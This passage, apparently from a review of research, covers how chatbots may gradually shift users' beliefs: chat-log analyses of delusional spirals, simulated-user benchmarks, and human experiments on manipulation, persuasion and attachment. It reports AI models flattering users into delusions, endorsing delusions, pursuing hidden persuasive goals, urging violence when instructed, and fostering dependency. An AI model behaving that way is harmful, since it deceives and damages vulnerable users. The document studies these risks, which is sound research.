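Dohnány and colleagues expect people with certain mental health conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so lose chances to check their ideas with others. Isolated people are likely to talk to chatbots more and to see them as human. Most of this reasoning is based on what psychiatrists already know about these conditions, not on studies that followed such people as they used chatbots. According to Dohnány and colleagues, there is limited direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to influence.

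The logs are consistent with this but can't confirm it. In 16 of the 19 logs, the user expressed isolation in at least five messages, and in 15, the user mentioned having a mental disorder, or believing they had one, at least that often. People confirmed 9 of 10 of Gemini's matches for isolation but only 6 of 10 for disorders, so the second count is less reliable. Also, many people will mention loneliness five times in thousands of messages, and some users may have become isolated because of the chatbot. To tell whether loneliness came first, researchers would have to question people before they start using a chatbot regularly.

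## Tests that use simulated users

A chat log records only one run of a conversation, and evaluators can't ethically repeat it with a person who is becoming deluded. They can repeat it many times with a simulated user. What they can learn about people this way depends on how they model the user, and their approaches range from a formula for rational belief to the recorded messages of real users.

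### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

The simplest simulated user is an equation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their user wonders, for example, whether vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

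1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
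4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

If vaccines were dangerous, the two probabilities in the second step would be swapped. An alarming fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each alarming reply multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. She starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. One alarming reply raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. A second takes her to 69 percent and a third to 77 percent. A reassuring reply divides the odds by 1.5, which cancels out one alarming reply. Once she has had 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones, she is over 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

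An impartial chatbot gives alarming replies two times in five, so the chance that they ever outnumber its other replies by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. A chatbot that always flatters confirms whatever the simulated user happens to say first, which makes her more likely to say it again, and she ends up deluded about half the time. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 100 percent. Even at 10 percent, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The paper cites a rough estimate that leading models have sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 percent.

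For comparison, they also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, whatever the user had said. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the flattering chatbot at every rate above zero, so flattery did more harm than false information alone.

### A chatbot that cannot lie, and a user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate, because the chatbot could flatter the user by choosing which of two facts to report. At least one of the two facts is alarming in 64 percent of rounds, and a chatbot that always flatters will report it if the user has just voiced fear. An impartial chatbot would report an alarming fact only 40 percent of the time. If the user has just said that vaccines are safe, the flattering chatbot reports an alarming fact only when both facts are alarming,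 which happens in 16 percent of rounds. With the flattering chatbot, alarming and reassuring replies are equally likely when the user is about 71 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. Above that level, most replies push her further towards the false belief, and three alarming replies at the start are enough to take her past it. The woman whose chatbot asked about every slight at work and ignored every kindness was in much the same position.

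In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and keeps estimating how often it does so. Spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 percent they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 60 percent upwards they declined, because she noticed the constant agreement and discounted it. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled this suspicious user more than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

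The paper's large effects all come from the user who wrongly trusts the chatbot. She is an "ideal Bayesian", as the title says, but she reasons from a false assumption. Because the suspicious user's assumptions are correct, she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible.

The model shows that a spiral doesn't require careless thinking or a chatbot that aims to persuade. It can't show how often real people spiral, because the simulated user gets all her information from the chatbot for 100 rounds and has no friends or family to suggest another explanation.

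### A simulated person compared with real ones

Real people don't update their beliefs by a constant factor. PersuasionTrace, the software behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, records how their beliefs change during a conversation. Participants discussed a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which argued against the side they leaned towards. They rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 at the start, after each of GPT-5's messages (usually four) and at the end.

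A clustering program sorted 84 of these belief trajectories into two groups. In one, 44 people barely moved, finishing about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then part of the way back, and finished about 44 points closer. The average for everyone, about 23 points, describes neither group. But this kind of program always finds as many groups as the researcher asks for, and the paper acknowledges that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall, so there may be a continuum rather than two kinds of people.

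The researchers then built a simulated target of persuasion around a small network of related beliefs. For example, someone's view of whether social media make people stupid might depend on whether they think short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims. Each claim strengthens or weakens the relevant beliefs, the network calculates how this changes belief in the main statement, and the language model writes a reply that reflects the result. For comparison, the researchers used two ordinary simulated targets, which were language models that only played the person. One of them also received a description of the network.

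GPT-5.4 read each conversation and the target's ratings, then scored how human the target seemed from 0 to 100. Across 50 conversations of each kind, the network target averaged 81, real people 80, and the ordinary targets between 64 and 65. Because the score is a language model's impression, a simulated target could score high by showing whatever signs GPT-5.4 associates with people, even if it didn't change its mind when people would.

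A more direct test gave each simulated target the same starting beliefs as a real participant and measured how far the target's final beliefs differed from the participant's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network target and 0.145 for the ordinary targets, so the network's large advantage almost disappeared. Using another real person with similar starting beliefs to predict the participant's final beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The test covered only 76 people and one statement, and the paper presents it as a pilot.

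The ordinary targets failed more obviously when a program merely repeated that the statement was true, or that it was false. This moved them 8 to 10 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In a conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved one target from 3 to 92, while GPT-5 hardly moved it. Repetition also makes statements seem truer to people, but research on this effect has found nothing like an 89-point jump.

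The choice of simulated user affects how models score. The researchers ranked the repeating program against five leading models as persuaders. It came first or second of the six with an ordinary target, and last with the network target. A company that used simulated users to find its least persuasive model could get a different answer by changing the simulation.

### Role-played users

Most tests nevertheless simulate the user with an ordinary language model that is given a written character. The best known is Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025). The open model Kimi K2 plays a suggestible "seeker", the tested model replies for 20 turns, and a third model labels the replies. The labels cover protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting that the user seek help, and risky behaviour, such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. The Decoder reported early results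 in which GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reused this method and printed the instructions given to Kimi K2, which played the user. They tell it to trust the chatbot and let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to be the main instigator. This last rule is sensible because it makes the tested model's contribution easier to see. But the instructions also forbid Kimi K2 to end the conversation and require it to revive the conversation if it stalls. The test therefore can't show how many people would have left early, which matters because nine in ten guests in Barker's study of the London workshops went home without joining.

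A model's result can depend on which character the simulated user plays. According to *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in conversations with the post's own simulated characters. An evaluator can reduce this variation by planning the user's side in advance, as *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) did with 16 structured scenarios of 12 turns each. All eight models in that test tended to go along with delusions rather than challenge them. However, the more closely an evaluator scripts the user, the less the user can react to what the model writes.

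### The programming interface and the chat window

Evaluators usually use software to send messages to a model through its programming interface, while ordinary users type into a chat window, where the company may add its own instructions and safety filters. To compare the two, Kirgis and colleagues took 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages and tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways, in 56 conversations of 20 turns. For the chat window, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two people graded each reply for four protective and four risky behaviours, and rated each instance from 1 to 3.

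| Model and route | Risky behaviour, average score per turn | Protective behaviour, average score per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, programming interface | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, chat window | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, programming interface | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, chat window | 2.3 | 3.2 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat window, so a normal automated test, which uses the API, would have overstated the risk to people using the chat window. GPT-5 seemed slightly worse in the chat window, but with 14 conversations in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI had presented the API versions in its documentation as suitable for evaluating the chat models.

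The date of a test also matters. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much risky behaviour as protective behaviour when tested through the API. Two months later, the ratio had reversed, although the model name was the same.

Two models can also have nearly the same average and behave quite differently. In the chat window, GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged 0.81 and 0.85 over 20 turns for referring the user to outside help. GPT-4o did this most around the fourth turn and less after that, whereas GPT-5 did it increasingly, with a peak near the end. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for a user who is getting worse.

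The individual grades are less certain than they look in the table. The two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5, which also graded the replies, than with the other human. The broad comparison between the four conditions was the same whoever graded the replies. The study used only temporary chats without memory, so it didn't test chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

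Kimi K2 also didn't always imitate a human convincingly. In one conversation, it wrote that it had called a crisis line, was riding in an ambulance and had arrived at the hospital, all while continuing to chat. GPT-5 replied encouragingly and didn't point out anything odd.

### Counting attempts to persuade

An evaluator who doubts that simulated users are good judges of persuasion can ignore whether they are persuaded and measure whether the model tries to persuade them. The research organisation FAR.AI took this approach in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instructed models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from the merits of cake to kidnapping for ransom, and a separate model judged whether each message contained an attempt to persuade. The simulated user only had to keep the conversation going.

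Many models complied. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince the user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30 percent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. After the researchers informed Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 tried to persuade users on extreme topics at least 50 percentage points less often than the versions they had tested.

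Kowal and colleagues give a good reason for counting failed attempts. A model that tries to recruit people for terrorism could do serious harm even if it almost never succeeds. But the test measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade, so it is better evidence about deliberate misuse than about what a chatbot does when nobody has asked it to persuade anyone. It also detects only attempts that a judge can recognise in a single message, so a chatbot that asks sympathetically about one slight every evening would probably pass.

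### Analysts who play the user

People can also play the user. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Claude, the companion app Replika and Arya, a chatbot from the far-right-friendly platform Gab. Two analysts posed as users with antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant concerns who were curious, already convinced or looking for a way to act. The analysts began each conversation with two standard messages, then followed a loose script or improvised. They rated all 1,800 replies for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

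Arya alone produced 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Among the other nine chatbots, about one reply in 30 was high-risk, and companion apps did worse than general-purpose ones. The riskier replies most often did harm by validating a conspiracy theory, not by inciting violence. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down while recognising where they might be heading.

The average risk among the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, which is the most interesting result for gradual influence. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards could weaken as conversations go on. But the analysts were supposed to press harder wherever a chatbot validated something harmful, so the later questions may have been more difficult. An evaluator could check by putting the last question to the same chatbot at the start of a new conversation. If the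 reply is just as risky, the rise is due to the question rather than the length of the conversation.

The analysts knew what they were looking for and were in no danger of being radicalised, so their ratings describe how risky the replies looked to experts. This design can't show whether such replies would move a lonely nineteen-year-old towards extremism.

### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator can reuse real users' messages instead of inventing a user. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 of the 19 logs of delusional spirals. At each user message, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that point and writes its own reply. A judge model scores the reply, the test discards it, and the next message comes from the original log.

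In this test, the user's messages are real, but they were written in reply to a different chatbot. Even if the tested model's second reply would have brought the user back to reality, the user's third message stays the same. The test is useful for measuring how a model behaves when it enters a conversation that has already gone wrong, but it can't show whether the model would have let the conversation reach that point.

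It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with a new run of GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, than with the original logs. In the logs, 86 percent of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The rate was 50 percent when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, and 16 percent for GPT-5.4. They had chosen these stretches of the logs because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, and a second run won't reproduce every bad reply.

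Replaying also lets an evaluator keep the user's message the same and change how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 messages of history raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41 percent. In a separate analysis, 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for how much of it the history already contained. These results show more directly that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards than the radicalisation test does, because the user's words don't become harsher.

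### Drift in the model's own opinions

Some benchmarks with similar names measure something else. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, try to find out what positions a model takes on contested topics. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, cite earlier work in which models' stated positions changed as conversations got longer. A model could come to share a user's opinion without the user's belief changing, and a chatbot could gradually wear a user down without ever changing its own position.

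BeliefShift tests whether a model keeps track of a user's changing opinions. It contains 2,400 written histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which the user's beliefs change according to a fixed schedule. A model scores well if it recognises, for example, that the user no longer believes what they wrote three weeks ago. Since the schedule determines the user's beliefs, nothing the tested model writes can alter them, so the scores can't measure influence on people. The benchmark does distinguish changes that follow new evidence from changes that follow only the model's nudging, which studies of real users also need to do.

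### What simulated users can establish

Evaluators can use simulated users to test how a model responds to particular messages. If GPT-4o-mini argues for attacking strangers, that is evidence of how it behaves even though the user was simulated. Evaluators can also change one thing at a time, such as the interface or the length of the history, and see whether the model's behavior changes, which they can't do with logs. But to know how often the model behaves that way in ordinary use, they need to know what real people write.

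Simulated users don't write quite like people. The best evidence comes from tests of AI assistants on practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to one another and not realistically frustrated or unclear. The assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users also exposed different failures than real users did.

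The resulting error could make a test overstate or understate manipulation. An agreeable simulated user may follow a chatbot into a delusion that most people would dismiss. It may also never write the frantic messages at four in the morning that bring out a chatbot's worst replies.

Simulated changes of belief are even less reliable. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six language models tried to predict each person's final answers from their profile and starting view. The simulated views changed more often than the participants' views did, but by smaller amounts. Without the person's real starting view, all six models failed,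 and details of age or personality didn't consistently help.

When the models did have the real starting views, five of the six showed no statistically significant bias in one direction. That is fairly reassuring for a test of one conversation, but not for a test of a hundred. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from people's by 0.058 on a five-point scale, too little for the study to distinguish from zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, this is about 1.5 points, three times the half point per conversation in the example of the woman and her colleagues. If a simulated user made an error of that size in the same direction after each of 130 conversations, its views could move across the whole scale even if the chatbot had no influence. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift. To detect it, researchers would have to ask real people about their beliefs repeatedly over the same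 period.

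## Experiments that measure belief change in people

Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how much people's beliefs change after they talk to a chatbot. A few researchers questioned people again weeks or months later, and even fewer had them talk to a chatbot repeatedly.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with separate studies of public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their support for a policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or state their preference between two food supplements.

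The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group read six cards that favoured one option. The other two chatted for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one of these groups, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. In the other, it had instructions not to deceive people or invent facts.

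Everyone then gave a second rating and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their study bonus. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became more convinced | 47% | 55% | 56% |
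| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became more convinced | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became more convinced | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on switching cover only people who started on the other side. People counted as "more convinced" if they started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

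The largest effect was in finance, where the odds of becoming more convinced were 4.8 times as high with the manipulative model as with the cards. This is partly because the finance cards were weak, making only 17 percent of readers more convinced. The health cards, which participants took for reviews from a focus group, made 58 percent more convinced. Among people who talked to the manipulative model, the share who became more convinced was lowest in finance, so the study doesn't show that people are easiest to manipulate about money.

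The effects on spending were smaller. The model significantly increased investment, but its effects on donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance. People invested their bonus in their own final strategy, so investing showed confidence in that strategy, not necessarily agreement with the model.

Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less often, but they were more willing to act. A company that tests a model only on British volunteers may therefore learn little about its effect on Indian users.

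### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one technique in 30.3 percent of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when the tested model had only a hidden goal. Despite this difference in propensity to manipulate, the model's efficacy in influencing participants differed only slightly between the two groups, and the differences were not statistically significant.

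One possible reason is that most of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations about UK policy. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the debaters' message length and speed, the models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A checklist of appeals to fear and guilt would miss a model that persuades people with many false claims.

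Appeals to fear or guilt may also backfire. In the policy studies, people changed their beliefs less often when the model used these appeals, and more often when it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the user's sources of information. The second finding fits the idea that discrediting outsiders is an important pattern to look for. But the model could choose its techniques in response to the person. If it appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, those appeals would be associated with failure even if they didn't cause it. Researchers would have to assign techniques at random to learn which ones work.

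Labelling errors could also hide a real link between techniques and outcomes. The language model that did the labelling was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on difficult ones.

Manipulation can sometimes make a model more persuasive. In the health studies, 55 percent of people switched supplements when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 41 percent when it had only a hidden goal. The researchers did not count manipulative techniques in those conversations, so nobody knows how much more often the model used them. Developers still can't use a count of manipulative messages to estimate how many people will change their minds.

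The count also depends on whether the model is talking to people or simulated users. With simulated users, it used manipulative techniques in 64.5 percent of replies when told to manipulate and 22.3 percent when it had only a hidden goal, more than twice as often as with people. The model's instructions could be more adversarial when no people were involved, which may explain part of the difference.

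### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested manipulation in realistic conversations with a chatbot. Its 1,035 participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive, such as promoting risky investments. In others, it had a beneficial one or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more is generally good even if the risk is high.

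Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction, but many moves cancelled out and the median change was near zero. Some of the movement must also come from people's ordinary inconsistency when they answer the same question twice. The comparison between incentives is more informative. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

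The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. Nearly all the resulting scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to read a conversation and predict the person's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 across four models, and knowing the person's age, personality and values didn't consistently help. But the predictions were less useful than these correlations suggest. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, while predicting the average change for every participant would have given an error of about 22 points, the same as the worst model's. The models had also seen each person's first rating, which alone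 helps predict the change, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

A chatbot may change people's opinions without having a hidden goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found that opinions shifted relative to a control group even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

### What remains after weeks or months

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up so far, contacting their participants again in September 2026. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Immediately after talking to an AI, these people had been 12.9 points closer to its position than a control group who had chatted about a nonpolitical topic. At the follow-up, the difference was 1.9 points, or about 14 percent of the original effect. The 95 percent confidence interval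 runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share that lasted could be between about 3 and 26 percent. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and detected no effect. The estimated difference between the AI and professional fundraisers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so the AI could still have had a small advantage.

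A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found no fading. In it, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each participant then discussed four of these cases with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. On a nine-point scale, harsh judgements softened from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and lenient ones hardened from 3.2 to 4.4. When 47 of the participants returned after 14 to 16 days, both averages had moved slightly further in the same directions, to 6.8 and 4.7.

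| Experiment | Outcome | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | One month | 36 to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | Five to ten months | About 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations | About four and a half months | No detectable effect |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | About two weeks | The full effect or slightly more |

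The simplest reason for the disagreement is that two weeks is much shorter than ten months. What people encounter in between also matters. Someone persuaded about a tax policy will probably hear the other side on the news, but nobody is likely to argue with them about an imaginary manager. The type of belief may matter too. Costello and colleagues found a reduction in conspiracy beliefs that persisted over two months. Evidence against a specific factual claim may stay convincing longer than a general case for a policy.

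The design of the moral study could also have produced part of its result. Teng and colleagues had the chatbot argue for leniency when the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. But ratings vary by chance, so someone who gives an unusually harsh rating will tend to give a milder one next time, even if nothing persuades them in between. This regression to the mean would move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the change would not fade. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because they covered both harsh and lenient ratings, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing.

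It is even harder to measure how long the effects of covert manipulation last. The Google DeepMind study and *The Hidden Puppet Master* both ended by telling participants about the deception, as research ethics requires. If researchers questioned these participants again a month later, they would measure the combined effect of the manipulation and the explanation. Explaining the deception only after the follow-up would avoid this, but participants might then live for a month with a false belief that the researchers gave them.

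### A month of conversations

Carrillo and colleagues created the Talk2AI dataset to help researchers study repeated conversations. They assigned each participant to one of four models and one of three topics: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each of four weekly sessions, participants reported any change of opinion, rated how firmly they held to their original arguments, and stated how much of an imaginary 100 euros they would keep instead of giving to charity.

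These reports don't show how a participant's belief moved over the month. Someone who reports a change of 10 points every week for four weeks may have moved 40 points in one direction, or moved back and forth and ended where they started. Every participant also talked to a model, so there is no comparison with people who spent the month without one. The conversations were unlike ordinary use, because the site gave participants prompts for challenging the model, and the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject.

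*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study of people's conversations with an AI about misinformation. A measure of how much participants agreed with the AI rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent, but their independent reasoning did not measurably improve. They may have come to rely on the AI too much, though agreeing more often with a source that is usually right can also be sensible.

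The best evidence on repeated contact comes from the month-long trial by the UK AI Security Institute that Gausen described. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) give the full results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. The warmer versions encouraged a relationship with the user, for instance by simulating emotions or claiming personal experiences. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

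Enjoyment and attachment developed differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month by about two points a week across all versions. It was higher with the warm versions and rose more steeply with them. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect how people feel about endings. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high for them as for people who had had only one conversation.

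For 23 percent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would show the same pattern if wanting and liking rose or fell at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence, since about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

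The trial also measured how strongly people believed that AI is really conscious, which the model had not been instructed to argue for. After a month, people who had talked to warm versions of the model rated this idea 4.9 points higher than those who had talked to cold ones. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The influence seems to build up over many sessions, although most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

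Another explanation is that one conversation may have a similar effect that soon wears off. The people who had one conversation answered a month after it, while the others answered at the end of a month of daily conversations. The researchers also did not assign people at random to one conversation or many. Questioning the daily users again a month after their last session would help to separate the effect of a recent conversation from the accumulated effect of many.

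Surprisingly, memory made little difference. Some participants had a version that could draw on their earlier chats. They noticed, but memory mostly didn't affect how much they liked the model or how attached they became. It did make them slightly more likely to see the model as a friend and to feel that AI seems conscious. The conversations were short and spanned only one month, so the result is weak evidence about how memory affects someone who has used a chatbot for a year.

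### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A person's behaviour can change without much change in their beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and submit the form. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a control group. Attitudes to the petitions also improved, but by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

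The researchers then asked whether the approaches that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Because these correlations are across approaches rather than people, they don't show that an individual's change of attitude was unrelated to whether they signed. They are also imprecise because there were so few approaches. By the usual formula, an observed correlation of 0.05 across 15 cases is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

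Other results are better evidence that changing attitudes is separate from getting people to sign. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures combined several techniques and raised signing by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the effect on signing was concentrated among those who already did and so could sign without changing their minds.

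The prisoners in Korea who signed peace petitions without believing in them did so under pressure, while many of the signers in these experiments agreed with the cause and needed only prompting. Measuring only beliefs would not detect the influence in either case. If the woman in the earlier example already distrusts her colleagues, a chatbot could get her to resign without making her distrust them any more.

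### How far the sceptics are right

These experiments are good evidence that large and lasting persuasion is rare. After several months, the average effect of the most persuasive models tested so far, arguing as well as they could, was about two points. The researchers had paid people for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a political chatbot that much attention without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues add that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Even among people who talked to a warm chatbot for a month, the belief that AI is conscious moved by only about five points. These results fit Barker's finding that most people left the Unification Church's workshops without joining.

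The evidence is strongest against the claim that one conversation can permanently convert almost anyone. It is weaker against gradual influence, because the longest follow-up measured how much of the effect remained after people had stopped discussing the issue with the persuader. A regular user of an AI may talk to it again the next evening, before most of the effect has faded.

If an effect lost 60 percent of its size every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The surviving 14 percent suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In the earlier example, a chatbot moves a woman's belief by half a point in each of 130 conversations over six months. If each half point fades along a smooth curve to 40 percent of its size after one month and 14 percent after ten, she would end the six months about 20 points above where she started, at 40 out of 100. The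 ends of the confidence interval give a rise of about 14 to 25 points. This calculation combines results from different experiments and assumes that the twentieth conversation moves her as much as the first, which no experiment has tested.

Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. An average effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone's beliefs moved slightly, or that 5 percent of people moved by 38 points and the rest not at all. In the PersuasionTrace experiment, about half of the participants barely changed their beliefs during the conversation. Sceptics can therefore be right that AI, on the whole, has little effect on the typical user, even if it seriously harms a small minority.

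Finally, an effect can matter even if it doesn't last. The AI's influence on donations had faded by the follow-up, but Save the Children had already received the money. Someone who quits her job or breaks off contact with her sister during a bad month may change her mind a few months later, when it is too late to undo what she did.

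## Designing an evaluation of gradual belief change

To find out whether a chatbot gradually changes people's beliefs, researchers would have to follow its users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. Nobody has carried out the design proposed below, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately. The closest precedent is a four-week trial in which Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold versions of one model.

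### Four groups

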